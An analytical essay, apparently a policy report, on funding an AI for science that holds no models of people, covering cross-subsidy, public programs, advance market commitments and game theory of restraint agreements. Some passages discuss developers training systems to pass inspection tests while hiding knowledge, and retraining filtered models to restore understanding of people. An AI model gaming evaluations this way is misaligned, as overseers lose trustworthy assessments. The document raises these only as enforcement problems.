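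An AI developer's customers can switch to a competitor. If Anthropic or OpenAI raised its prices by a few percent to fund a science-only AI, some of its customers would move to the other.

### How Google paid for DeepMind

DeepMind is a closer precedent because it built separate scientific systems, including AlphaFold. Google bought the company in 2014 and covered its losses for years. In 2019 DeepMind lost £476.6 million on revenue of £265.5 million, and Google waived a £1.1 billion loan, according to BusinessLive's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020).

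DeepMind reported its first profit the following year, but its customers were other Alphabet companies, so the profit doesn't show that science had begun to make money. A source quoted in ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* said the amount they paid could be "entirely arbitrary". In 2024, all £1,325 million of DeepMind's revenue still came from within the group, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, and the directors still relied on a written promise of support from Google.

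Google paid for AlphaFold, a science-only system, without first building the kind of AI that such a system is meant to replace. Most of Google's money came from advertising, and it finished AlphaFold before it sold a general assistant. Predicting which advertisements people will click requires models of people, but much narrower ones than an assistant's. Anthropic and OpenAI have no business comparable to Google's advertising.

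After ChatGPT appeared, Google tied DeepMind more closely to its products. In 2023 it combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and DeepMind now helps build Gemini. Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles* quotes Hassabis as saying he would have "left AI in the lab for longer, done more things like AlphaFold". DeepMind kept building separate scientific models after the merger, such as AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome. Isomorphic Labs also builds separate models, but it now depends on funding from outside investors and drug companies as well as Alphabet.

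### Science programs at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly apply their general models to science. Users of Claude Science, for example, work with a "generalist coordinating agent", according to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026). GPT-Rosalind is more specialized, but it is still a use-restricted version of a general model.

Anthropic has also begun to look for drugs itself. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organizations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and its own programs on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026) reports that the company has set up a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area for physical experiments and bought a biotechnology AI startup for $400 million in stock.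 Paying in stock is another way to fund science from an assistant, because the shares get most of their value from Claude.

OpenAI had a separate science division until April 2026, when it divided the work among the teams responsible for models, products and infrastructure. Quartz (2026) reports that Prism, the division's research tool, went to the team behind the coding product Codex. OpenAI has since continued to develop GPT-Rosalind, and in November it offered 200,000 researchers free access to its best models. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* called the April change a dismantlement, which now seems too strong given this later work. If each of those researchers used $20 of computing a month, the offer would cost $48 million a year. But it also introduces scientists to a product their employers might later buy, whereas a science-only AI would not bring the assistant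 any new customers.

General models are also beginning to do work that once required specialized ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the company's general models attached to five different targets. OpenAI has also moved its robotics researchers to other teams, which Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, links to new thinking about how to build general-purpose robots. Each success by a general model makes it harder for a manager to justify paying for a separate system, unless safety is the reason for having one.

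### What the computing power could have earned

The opportunity cost of a science-only AI is what its developer could have earned from the best alternative use of the same resources. For an AI company, the scarcest of those resources is often computing power.

Suppose a developer gives a science-only AI computing power that costs $1 billion a year, and the system earns $800 million. The developer would record a loss of $200 million. But if its general assistant brings in $2 for every dollar of computing used to serve customers, the same chips could have earned $2 billion there. The developer would be $1.2 billion worse off than if it had used them for the assistant.

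The cost is lower if the developer can rent replacements. In general it is

min(V, P) − R

where V is what the computing power would have earned from the assistant, P is the price of replacing it and R is what the science-only AI earns.

| Replacement computing | Cost of running the science-only AI |
|---|---|
| Not available | $1.2 billion |
| Available at a 50% premium | $0.7 billion |
| Available at the normal price | $0.2 billion |

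The developer could also have used the chips to train its next assistant. At a 50% margin, training would be worth more than serving customers if it prevented the loss of over $4 billion in assistant revenue. A company with $60 billion in revenue could easily lose that much, about 7%, if its next model were delayed or disappointing.

OpenAI faced a choice like this in March 2026, when it decided to close Sora, its video app. Sora reportedly cost about $1 million a day in computing, or $365 million a year, less than 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on coding and business customers, and it paused other "side quests" for the same reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The closure shows that a company can find a project too expensive to keep even when it costs a small share of revenue. Sora had also been losing users,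 though, so OpenAI may not treat a safety project the same way.

### The assistant that pays for its own replacement

The main objection to this kind of funding is that the developer has to build the kind of system it wanted to avoid and sell it to millions of people. Even if the science-only AI is safe, it doesn't make the assistant any less dangerous.

This funding also gives the developer a reason to expand the assistant. Mowshowitz, writing before Anthropic published full third-quarter accounts, puts the company's adjusted operating margin at 11%. At that margin, Anthropic needs about $91 billion of revenue to make $10 billion of profit. A filtered version with a $10 billion budget would therefore cost more than the entire profit from Anthropic's present business, so the assistant business would have to grow to pay for it.

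A science-only AI could still do some good alongside an assistant. Engineers might use it for designs that are hard to check, such as the transit system in Kumar and Garrabrant's example, so that their review stays independent. It would also give governments a working alternative if they later decided to restrict general assistants. Neither benefit removes the danger from the assistant, and the first depends on engineers choosing the science-only AI even when the assistant is more convenient.

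More ambitiously, the developer could stop improving its assistant and spend the income on improving the science-only AI instead. If the danger from human models grows with a system's general ability, an assistant held at today's level would be less dangerous than more capable versions. Researchers would have years to study it, and the most capable system would be the one without human models.

Funding a science-only system from a general assistant's revenue would require developers to separate their scientific work from the assistant much more sharply than they do now. Anthropic says its drug partnerships have taught it how it needs to improve Claude, so its scientific work currently makes the assistant more capable.

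### Whether competition would allow a frozen assistant

A frozen assistant would save its developer the cost of training successors, but it would gradually lose customers to better ones. If its gross profit starts at G a year and halves every h months, it can support a yearly science budget of B for

h × log₂(G / B) months

At Anthropic's recent revenue and a 50% margin, G is $33.5 billion. If profit halves every nine months, as assumed earlier, it would cover a $10 billion science budget for about 16 months. If profit took two years to halve, it would cover the budget for about three and a half years. Salaries and other costs would shorten both periods, though savings from the first year could extend them.

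The cheaper strict version could last much longer. The assistant's profit would cover a budget of $600 million a year for more than four years, even if that profit halved every nine months. By then, though, the frozen assistant would earn only about 2% of its original profit, and rivals with more capable assistants would have taken most of its market. By keeping its promise, the developer would have done little to reduce the total danger.

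Anthropic seems unwilling to try this alone. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, the company supports slowing AI development only if the whole industry does so. He also writes that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. With those expectations, it could hardly freeze its main product voluntarily.

Butler (2010) writes in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* that AT&T often delayed introducing its own inventions because, as a monopoly, it could spread them out to protect its returns. An AI developer without a monopoly would need its rivals to agree to hold back too.

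### Corporate structures that could protect the spending

Shareholders might object to an expensive system that earns less than an assistant. A company can limit shareholders' power to stop such a system, and Anthropic has limited that power more than most companies have.

Anthropic, like Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation. The public purpose in its filing is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could defend spending on a science-only AI under that purpose, but the company's legal status doesn't require it, and they could just as easily defend spending the same money on a better Claude.

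Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. They can give away nearly all their ordinary shares without losing this special share, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Outside investors therefore could not force Anthropic to cancel a science-only AI that its founders and trustees wanted. The special share lapses, however, if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days.

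Mowshowitz reports that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, so the founders' views matter more than the trust's independence suggests. He also regards the trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Nobody has yet tested whether it would defend a costly safety project against the company's managers.

Foundation ownership goes a step further by giving control to an organization with no private owners. It has worked for a long time in at least one research business, the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the company and uses part of its income from it to fund science. However, the foundation has never had to ask the company to give up its best product.

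OpenAI's record is less encouraging. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within days. The board had full legal authority, but it could not run the company without its employees. A foundation that tried to freeze a successful assistant might meet the same resistance, especially from employees whose shares would lose value.

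More recent evidence about OpenAI is harder to interpret. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Alphabet's founders have long held a majority of its votes. That may have made it easier to absorb DeepMind's early losses, but it did not keep DeepMind separate from Google's products once ChatGPT became a threat. Voting control protects managers from impatient shareholders, but customers can still choose a better assistant, and the managers themselves may decide they have to respond.

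A developer could better protect the money by giving it away before competition becomes severe. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At $80 a share, a stake of that size would be worth about $68 billion, enough to cover a science budget of $10 billion a year for almost seven years. An independent foundation with such a stake could sell the shares and keep paying for a science-only AI even if the company later lost interest. Buyers would pay $80 a share only if they expected the assistant to keep improving.

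## Public funding and government purchasing

A government could pay for a science-only AI out of taxes, without first building a general assistant to raise the money. The usual economic argument for this is spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people other than the developer. Suppose a science-only AI would cost $2 billion and lead to discoveries worth $20 billion, but its developer could collect only 5% of that value. The developer would lose $1 billion, so no investor would back it. If a government covered the loss, everyone else would gain $19 billion from $1 billion of public money.

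That argument justifies spending on science, but it applies equally to a general assistant that would make the same discoveries. A government has reason to prefer science-only AI only if it also values the lower risk to the public, another benefit that no customer pays for. So far, governments have mostly funded these aims separately. The US Genesis Mission pays for AI that speeds up research, while Canada and Germany are funding LawZero's work on safety.

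### Four ways to pay

When the government funds a grant or a public laboratory, it pays in advance and bears the loss if the project fails. In return, it can set conditions on how researchers build the system, including what data they train it on. This kind of funding suits the filtered version, because nobody has tested whether developers can filter an understanding of people out of technical text, and few companies would have a reason to pay for that experiment. The drawback is that researchers receive the money whether or not anybody uses the result.

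Access to publicly funded computers works like a grant that covers only computing, so a developer would still need money for staff, laboratory data and serving customers. Britain's £225 million Isambard-AI supercomputer, for example, gives researchers access to more than 5,000 AI chips. The owner of the machines can also record what data goes into each training run, which would make rules about training data easier to enforce.

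A prize pays only for success, so the competitors and their investors bear the risk. The organizer doesn't have to predict the winner but must define winning exactly. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a $10 million fund that the trading firm XTX Markets set up in 2023, rewards openly shared models that solve competition problems. Teams won its first two progress prizes by fine-tuning DeepSeekMath and Alibaba's Qwen, language models already trained on general text. A prize that specifies only the result will probably go to a team that starts from such a model, because that is cheaper than training one from scratch.

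In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy, or help others buy, a product that meets a specification. It pays for each unit customers order, so it spends little on a product that works but nobody wants.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. A vaccine had been available in the United States since 2000, but it cost more than $50 a dose and left out some strains common in Africa and Asia. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward vaccines that would suit poorer countries. To qualify, a vaccine had to cover the strains that caused at least 60% of serious pneumococcal disease in the region where it would be used.

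Each manufacturer promised to supply a certain number of doses a year for 10 years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it could claim a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to how much of the 200-million-dose annual target it promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year could claim 15%, or $225 million. It received this as an extra $3.50 a dose on about the first 64 million of its 300 million doses. The higher early price helped pay for factories, and the cap kept later doses affordable.

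*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that manufacturers developed three vaccines under the program, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer helped develop the idea, so he was not a neutral judge. GSK and Pfizer had suitable vaccines in late development before they signed up. The program is therefore good evidence that a commitment can persuade companies to build factories, but weaker evidence that it can persuade them to start research.

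A government could use the same method for the 20 narrow models in the earlier example, which would cost $600 million. It might add $2 to what laboratories paid for each of the first 300 million requests. If laboratories preferred a general assistant, the government would keep most of its money and the developer would bear the loss.

AI becomes outdated faster than vaccines do. A good vaccine stays useful for a decade or more, while the price of matching GPT-4 on science questions fell about 40-fold a year. A performance standard written in 2027 might be trivial to meet by 2029, so the government would have to overpay or tighten the standard after developers had already invested.

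### What the Genesis Mission pays for

The White House launched the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, in November 2025 to double the productivity of US science and engineering within a decade. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

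Many of these projects have little to do with people. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger projects that will share $159 million. One will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train new models, another will simulate a fusion device, and a third will speed up calculations in particle physics. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, concludes that ready-made language models will not be enough for the mission's goals, many of which need purpose-built models. The US government is already paying for systems close to the strict version because they suit the task, rather than for safety reasons.

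The mission's broader models are much less suitable. The Department of Energy is developing Genesis-Science-1 with the company Arcee AI as a model that laboratories can download and run themselves. It wants scientific text, code and documentation to train the model on, as well as expert demonstrations and rubrics for scoring the model's work (Department of Energy, 2026). Reviewers will check each contribution for scientific fit, legal rights, readiness and technical compatibility before making a final selection, but none of these checks excludes material about people.

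The model's intended work also involves some understanding of people. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a researcher who inherits an old program, a half-finished set of simulations and conflicting records. The model would have to decide which results to trust, choose the next test and write a report. Scientists would then judge whether its conclusions were sound. If the developers train it on those judgments, it will learn what scientists approve of, which is the information Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out.

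The mission also brings general assistants into government laboratories. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. IFP reports that members of the mission's consortium are expected to contribute computing power, AI tokens or expertise in return for access to the department's data and facilities. According to FedScoop, OpenAI wants more researchers at the national laboratories to use frontier models.

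### Other public programs

In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $152 million over five years for the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, to build open scientific models. Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* reports that the institute will train the models on scientific data and literature and publish all the training data. The program does not require the institute to filter out material about people, but outsiders will be able to see how much the data contains.

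European and British programs also support AI in science without asking developers to avoid modeling people. In November 2025 the European Commission started RAISE, a network meant to pool computing power, data and researchers, with €107 million for its pilot phase. Britain published an AI for Science Strategy the same month, backed by up to £137 million. One British project, OpenBind, has £8 million to measure how drug molecules attach to proteins. Its data could train a strict science-only system, since it contains nothing about what people think.

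LawZero is the only organization here whose public funding is mainly for safety. It began in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million in donations, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In September 2026 Canada and Germany agreed to give it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), worth a little over US$200 million. The money will pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing power in Canada, according to Riehl's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

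This is a large grant for AI safety but a small one for an AI company. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) describes a company that raised about five times as much before it was three months old. LawZero's grant also does not pay for an AI without human models. The Scientist AI design that Bengio and colleagues describe still has to predict how people plan and deceive, although LawZero (2025) says the system should "move beyond human imitation".

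### What these budgets could buy

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or about $69 million a day. The table compares funding for the public programs with that daily rate and with the cost of narrow models at $30 million each.

| Program | Sum | Equivalent spending by Anthropic | Narrow models it could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission commitments | Over $5 billion | 10 weeks | About 165 |
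| Department of Energy AI request for 2027 | $1.97 billion | 4 weeks | 65 |
| LawZero | Up to C$300 million (about US$215 million) | 3 days | 7 |
| UK AI for Science Strategy | Up to £137 million (about $180 million) | Under 3 days | 6 |
| National Science Foundation and Nvidia | $152 million | 2 days | 5 |
| RAISE pilot | €107 million (about $125 million) | Under 2 days | 4 |

The sums cover different periods, and the first two rows may overlap. Governments have promised much of the money to laboratories and instruments. The 2027 request in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes $225 million for the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Some of the rest would buy commercial AI tools.

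Even so, each program is large enough to pay for several strict systems. None could fund a filtered version that needed $10 billion a year for research, about five times the department's entire AI request.

A smaller filtered model would be much cheaper. Arcee has put the cost of its Trinity models, including one with 400 billion parameters, at about $20 million, salaries included. At that price, $100 million would pay for five such efforts, each with a stricter filter than the last. Comparing the results would show how much technical ability a model loses as its developers remove more material about people. This would give governments some evidence on whether a larger filtered model was worth paying for, though none of these smaller models would rival the best general assistants.

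### What a purchasing specification would have to say

A government that promised to buy science-only AI would have to define it in a contract. Performance is the easier part to define, because the contract could require a certain accuracy on unpublished protein structures or a certain number of machine-checked proofs.

For a strict system, the contract could list the training data allowed, such as measurements, simulations and machine-generated proofs, and forbid everything else. For a filtered system, it would have to specify what developers must remove from otherwise acceptable text, including chat transcripts, discussion threads and referees' reports. In both cases, it should forbid starting from a general model, training on a general assistant's outputs, or rewarding the system for human approval. Otherwise, a developer could meet the data rules but still indirectly introduce models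 of people.

The contract would also have to cover the whole product, because a developer could connect a science-only model to a general assistant that interprets customers' requests. The combined product would then model people even though its scientific part did not.

Inspectors could use training records to check compliance with the data rules, but they would also need to test the finished system. They might test whether it can predict choices in psychology experiments, as Centaur does, or which of two flawed designs a reviewer would accept. A poor score could mean that the system has no model of people, or only that it can't process the question. For example, a strict system that works with atomic positions would fail any test written in English.

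One way around this is to train the system further on human behavior and measure how quickly it learns. Let C₀ be the computation that a new, untrained model needs to reach a certain score, and C₁ the additional computation that the system under test needs. The system's head start is

1 − C₁ / C₀

If a new model needs 10²¹ operations and the system needs 4 × 10²⁰, the head start is 60%. That head start could come from hidden knowledge of people, but also from general skills such as reading English or recognizing patterns. If inspectors had a system they trusted to contain no human models, they could compare the two systems' head starts.

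Passing many tests does not prove that a system has no model of people. If the system shows no sign of one on n independent questions, the true rate of such signs could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 questions, that is 0.1%, or a million cases in a billion requests. This limit applies only if customers' requests resemble the test questions.

Developers who know the tests could also train their systems to pass them, which would hide the knowledge without removing it. Keeping the questions secret would help, but a government promising to pay for a product normally has to tell suppliers how it will judge the product. The vaccine commitment had less of this problem, because laboratories could measure which strains a vaccine protected against.

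Technical writing always carries some information about its authors, so the contract would have to set how much knowledge of humans a filtered system may have. No research has yet established what level would be safe. An official could choose a number, but suppliers might then meet it without providing the safety that justified the extra spending.

### Political turnover and incumbents

Public support can disappear after an election or a budget dispute. The Biden administration proposed an AI-for-science program, FASST, that never got past the planning stage, according to IFP. The Genesis Mission's future funding was also uncertain when IFP published its analysis, before the July awards. The 2027 budget request included $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support the mission, but the House of Representatives had signaled that it would not provide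 the money.

The same request would cut the budget of the department's Office of Science by 13%, to $7.1 billion, according to FedScoop. A general AI-for-science program may therefore compete for funding with the laboratories that supply its data. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

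The vaccine donors partly solved the problem of political turnover by having the World Bank guarantee their pledges, so manufacturers did not have to trust future governments to pay. A similar guarantee could protect a single purchase of science-only AI, but would be harder to arrange for a system that needed a new training run every few years.

Large AI companies might also shape the program to suit their own products. They have the expertise that officials need to write a specification, and they can offer laboratories free or discounted use of models that other customers have already paid for. IFP warns that Genesis partnerships should not simply hand money, data and expertise to industry. An incumbent could reasonably argue for judging systems only on their scientific results, which would favor general assistants.

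### Whether a general model is better value

A public buyer would also find it hard to reject a general model because of its cost. At the earlier price of eight cents per request, $100 million would buy 1.25 billion requests to Claude, and the government would not have to pay separately for training. Claude could also help scientists with grant applications and reports.

Suppose $1 billion spent on a general assistant would lead to discoveries worth $10 billion, while the same money spent on a science-only AI would lead to discoveries worth $8 billion. The science-only AI would be the better purchase only if its safety were worth more than $2 billion to the public. That is hard to argue while companies still sell general assistants to everyone else, because the public would still face most of the risk.

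This objection applies mainly to the filtered version, which would do much of the same work as an assistant. It is much weaker for a model of RNA structures or fusion plasma, which a laboratory may need whether or not it subscribes to Claude.

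## Agreements to forgo general assistants and the incentive to defect

Investors and public buyers would have much more reason to pay for a science-only AI if nobody sold general assistants. Shah conceded that restraint could work if every capable developer held back. But any one developer could then defect, meaning break the agreement, and have the market for assistants to itself.

### A game with two developers

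Suppose two developers agree to sell nothing but science-only AI. Each must then decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to keep the agreement or sell a general assistant. The table gives hypothetical payoffs, with the first developer's listed first.

| | Second developer keeps | Second developer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer keeps** | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| **First developer defects** | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |

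If the second developer keeps the agreement, the first gets 5 by keeping it too and 9 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by keeping the agreement and 4 by defecting. The first developer does better by defecting in both cases, so defecting is its dominant strategy. The second developer faces the same choice, so both defect and get 4, although both would have got 5 if they had kept the agreement.

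These payoffs must include more than profits. The market for general assistants is so much larger that two developers selling them would probably earn more than two selling science-only AI. Mutual restraint is worth more to the developers only if they also count the danger of general assistants or the cost of racing each other. Developers who thought assistants were safe would have no reason to agree to it.

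Trusting each other would not help. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, write that a company should cooperate if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where p is the probability that the other company cooperates, a is the payoff if both cooperate, b the payoff for cooperating alone, c for defecting alone and d if both defect. With the payoffs in the table, this becomes 1 + 4p > 4 + 5p, which is false for every probability.

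A penalty can change the result. If a defector has a 50% chance of getting caught and paying a fine F, its average payoff for defecting alone is 9 − F/2. That is less than the 5 it would get by keeping the agreement only if the fine is more than 8, twice the gain of 4. In general, the fine has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection, so with a 10% chance it would have to exceed 40.

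A fine of 7 is slightly too small to prevent defection, because each developer would want to be the only one that defects. A developer that expects the other to defect does better by keeping the agreement (1 rather than 0.5), but one that expects the other to keep it does better by defecting (5.5 rather than 5).

### Repeated play, more developers and open-weight models

Real developers would face this choice again and again, so each could threaten to sell assistants permanently if the other defected. Let δ be the present value of a dollar that arrives only once the other developer has noticed the defection and responded. A defector gets 9 a year until then and 4 a year afterward, so keeping the agreement pays at least as well if

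5 ≥ 9(1 − δ) + 4δ

which means that δ must be at least 0.8. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the threat works if the response comes within about 2.3 years.

The threat is weaker if a defector can build a lasting lead. If the defector still earned 5 a year once its rival had responded, because customers stayed with the assistant they knew, the threat would not deter it at all. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress would make the situation more like a game played only once.

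An agreement is harder to keep when more developers join it. If each has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 90% with two developers and 60% with 10. The threat of retaliation also becomes clumsier, because if nine developers start selling assistants to punish the tenth, they end the agreement themselves.

Open-weight models cause a different problem, because customers could keep using them as general assistants even if every company stopped selling assistants. Their developers publish the trained network, so anyone with suitable chips can run or modify it, and nobody can recall the copies. If competition from these models cut the payoff for mutual restraint from 5 to 3, the agreement would leave both developers worse off than selling assistants and getting 4 each, so they would no longer have an incentive problem to solve.

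### Two models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

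If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses

s = μ / (en)

or full safety if that is more than 1. The table uses this formula and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams to give the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
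| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Leaving out human models would be a costly safety measure of this kind. A low μ means a team gains a lot from skipping safety measures compared with skill, as it would if most customers wanted an AI that understood them. With two uninformed teams and an enmity of 1, reducing μ from 1 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 90%.

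The model assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas several companies sell assistants and keep replacing them. It is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk than for its percentages. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity between teams and encouraging them to merge.

The most surprising result in "Racing to the Precipice" is that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind, for example, cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Inspections could therefore increase risk if they revealed how capable a system was, but inspectors could report only whether a developer had trained on forbidden text. Askell and colleagues would favor inspections because openness about a company's intentions and actions can build trust.

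Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list five things that encourage cooperation: more trust, a higher payoff for mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse outcome if everyone defects. In the two-developer game, reducing the payoff for defecting alone from 9 to 4 would make cooperation worthwhile for a developer at least 75% sure that the other would cooperate. If a government's promise to buy science-only AI also raised the payoff for cooperating alone from 1 to 3, 50% confidence would be enough.

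They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admit may not be true of AI. They also treat cooperation as all or nothing and assume companies can see what their rivals are doing. But they think analyzing a single game understates the prospects for cooperation, since companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate.

Cooperation on safety would demand much less of companies than a science-only agreement. They would all invest an acceptable amount in safety and still compete to sell the same products, whereas a science-only agreement would require them to give up most of their market.

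### Why this agreement would be easy to break

On the lower of the earlier estimates, a filtered version could serve uses that make up at most 20% of Anthropic's revenue, so a general assistant could earn at least five times as much. If the payoff for defecting alone rose from 9 to 25 to reflect this, the fine needed to deter defection would rise from 8 to 40, at a 50% chance of detection. In the repeated game, the other developer would have to respond to a defection within about six months instead of 2.3 years.

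The defector would not have to wait long for the money either, since customers already know what assistants do and can switch quickly.

How quickly a developer could produce an assistant depends on which version of science-only AI it has built. With a use-restricted version, it would only have to change its terms of sale. A filtered version can already read and write, so its developer could train it further on text about people. A strict version has never learned a human language, so its developer would have to train an assistant almost from scratch.

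Experiments on other subjects suggest that filtering holds up fairly well against outsiders who try to restore the missing knowledge. Deep Ignorance found that filtered models resisted a substantial amount of further training on the missing subject, much better than models altered after training. Rathi and Radford's results on medicine were similar. However, the Deep Ignorance models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so a customer might give a filtered system some understanding of people by putting a psychology textbook in its prompt.

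These experiments tested whether filtering could stop an attacker who had a limited budget and needed material that was hard to find. A developer that wanted to defect would have its own chips, training software and engineers, and text about people is the easiest kind to find. Turning PaLM into Minerva took about 3% of the original training. If teaching a filtered model about people took the same share, the conversion would cost about $30 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. At a 50% margin, a developer could recover that in about six weeks by winning 1% of the Anthropic revenue that a filtered model can't compete for.

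Nobody has tried this conversion, and it might take far more training than that. But even $300 million would be small compared with the revenue at stake. An agreement that allowed filtered models would therefore need a way to monitor what developers did with them after training. It would probably also have to forbid publishing the models' weights, since anyone who downloaded them could attempt the same conversion.

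### Voluntary pledges and antitrust law

AI companies' statements in 2026 suggest that they would not give up general assistants unilaterally. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities and proposes three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third requires coordination between governments. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

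Amodei does not want to stop AI development, let alone withdraw assistants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and said Anthropic had taken some first steps toward following the proposed rules voluntarily.

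He also describes how one company's restraint can spread. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could spread the use of outside evaluators, who cost little compared with a company's revenue, but it is much less likely to persuade a rival to give up four-fifths of its sales.

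Outside evaluators could still make a science-only agreement easier to enforce. If they raised the chance of detecting a defector from 50% to 90%, the fine needed to deter defection in the original game would fall from 8 to about 4.4.

Written pledges have been weaker than that. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Comparing two older examples of self-regulation, Askell and colleagues write that the US nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, perhaps because the nuclear body is backed by a government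 regulator that can impose sanctions.

Companies that made a firmer agreement among themselves might break the law. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement not to sell a popular product is an obvious target. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work.

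AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration believes the companies want to protect themselves from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an exemption to a defense bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

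Companies already face this legal risk. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit accusing the four companies of illegally coordinating to slow AI development.

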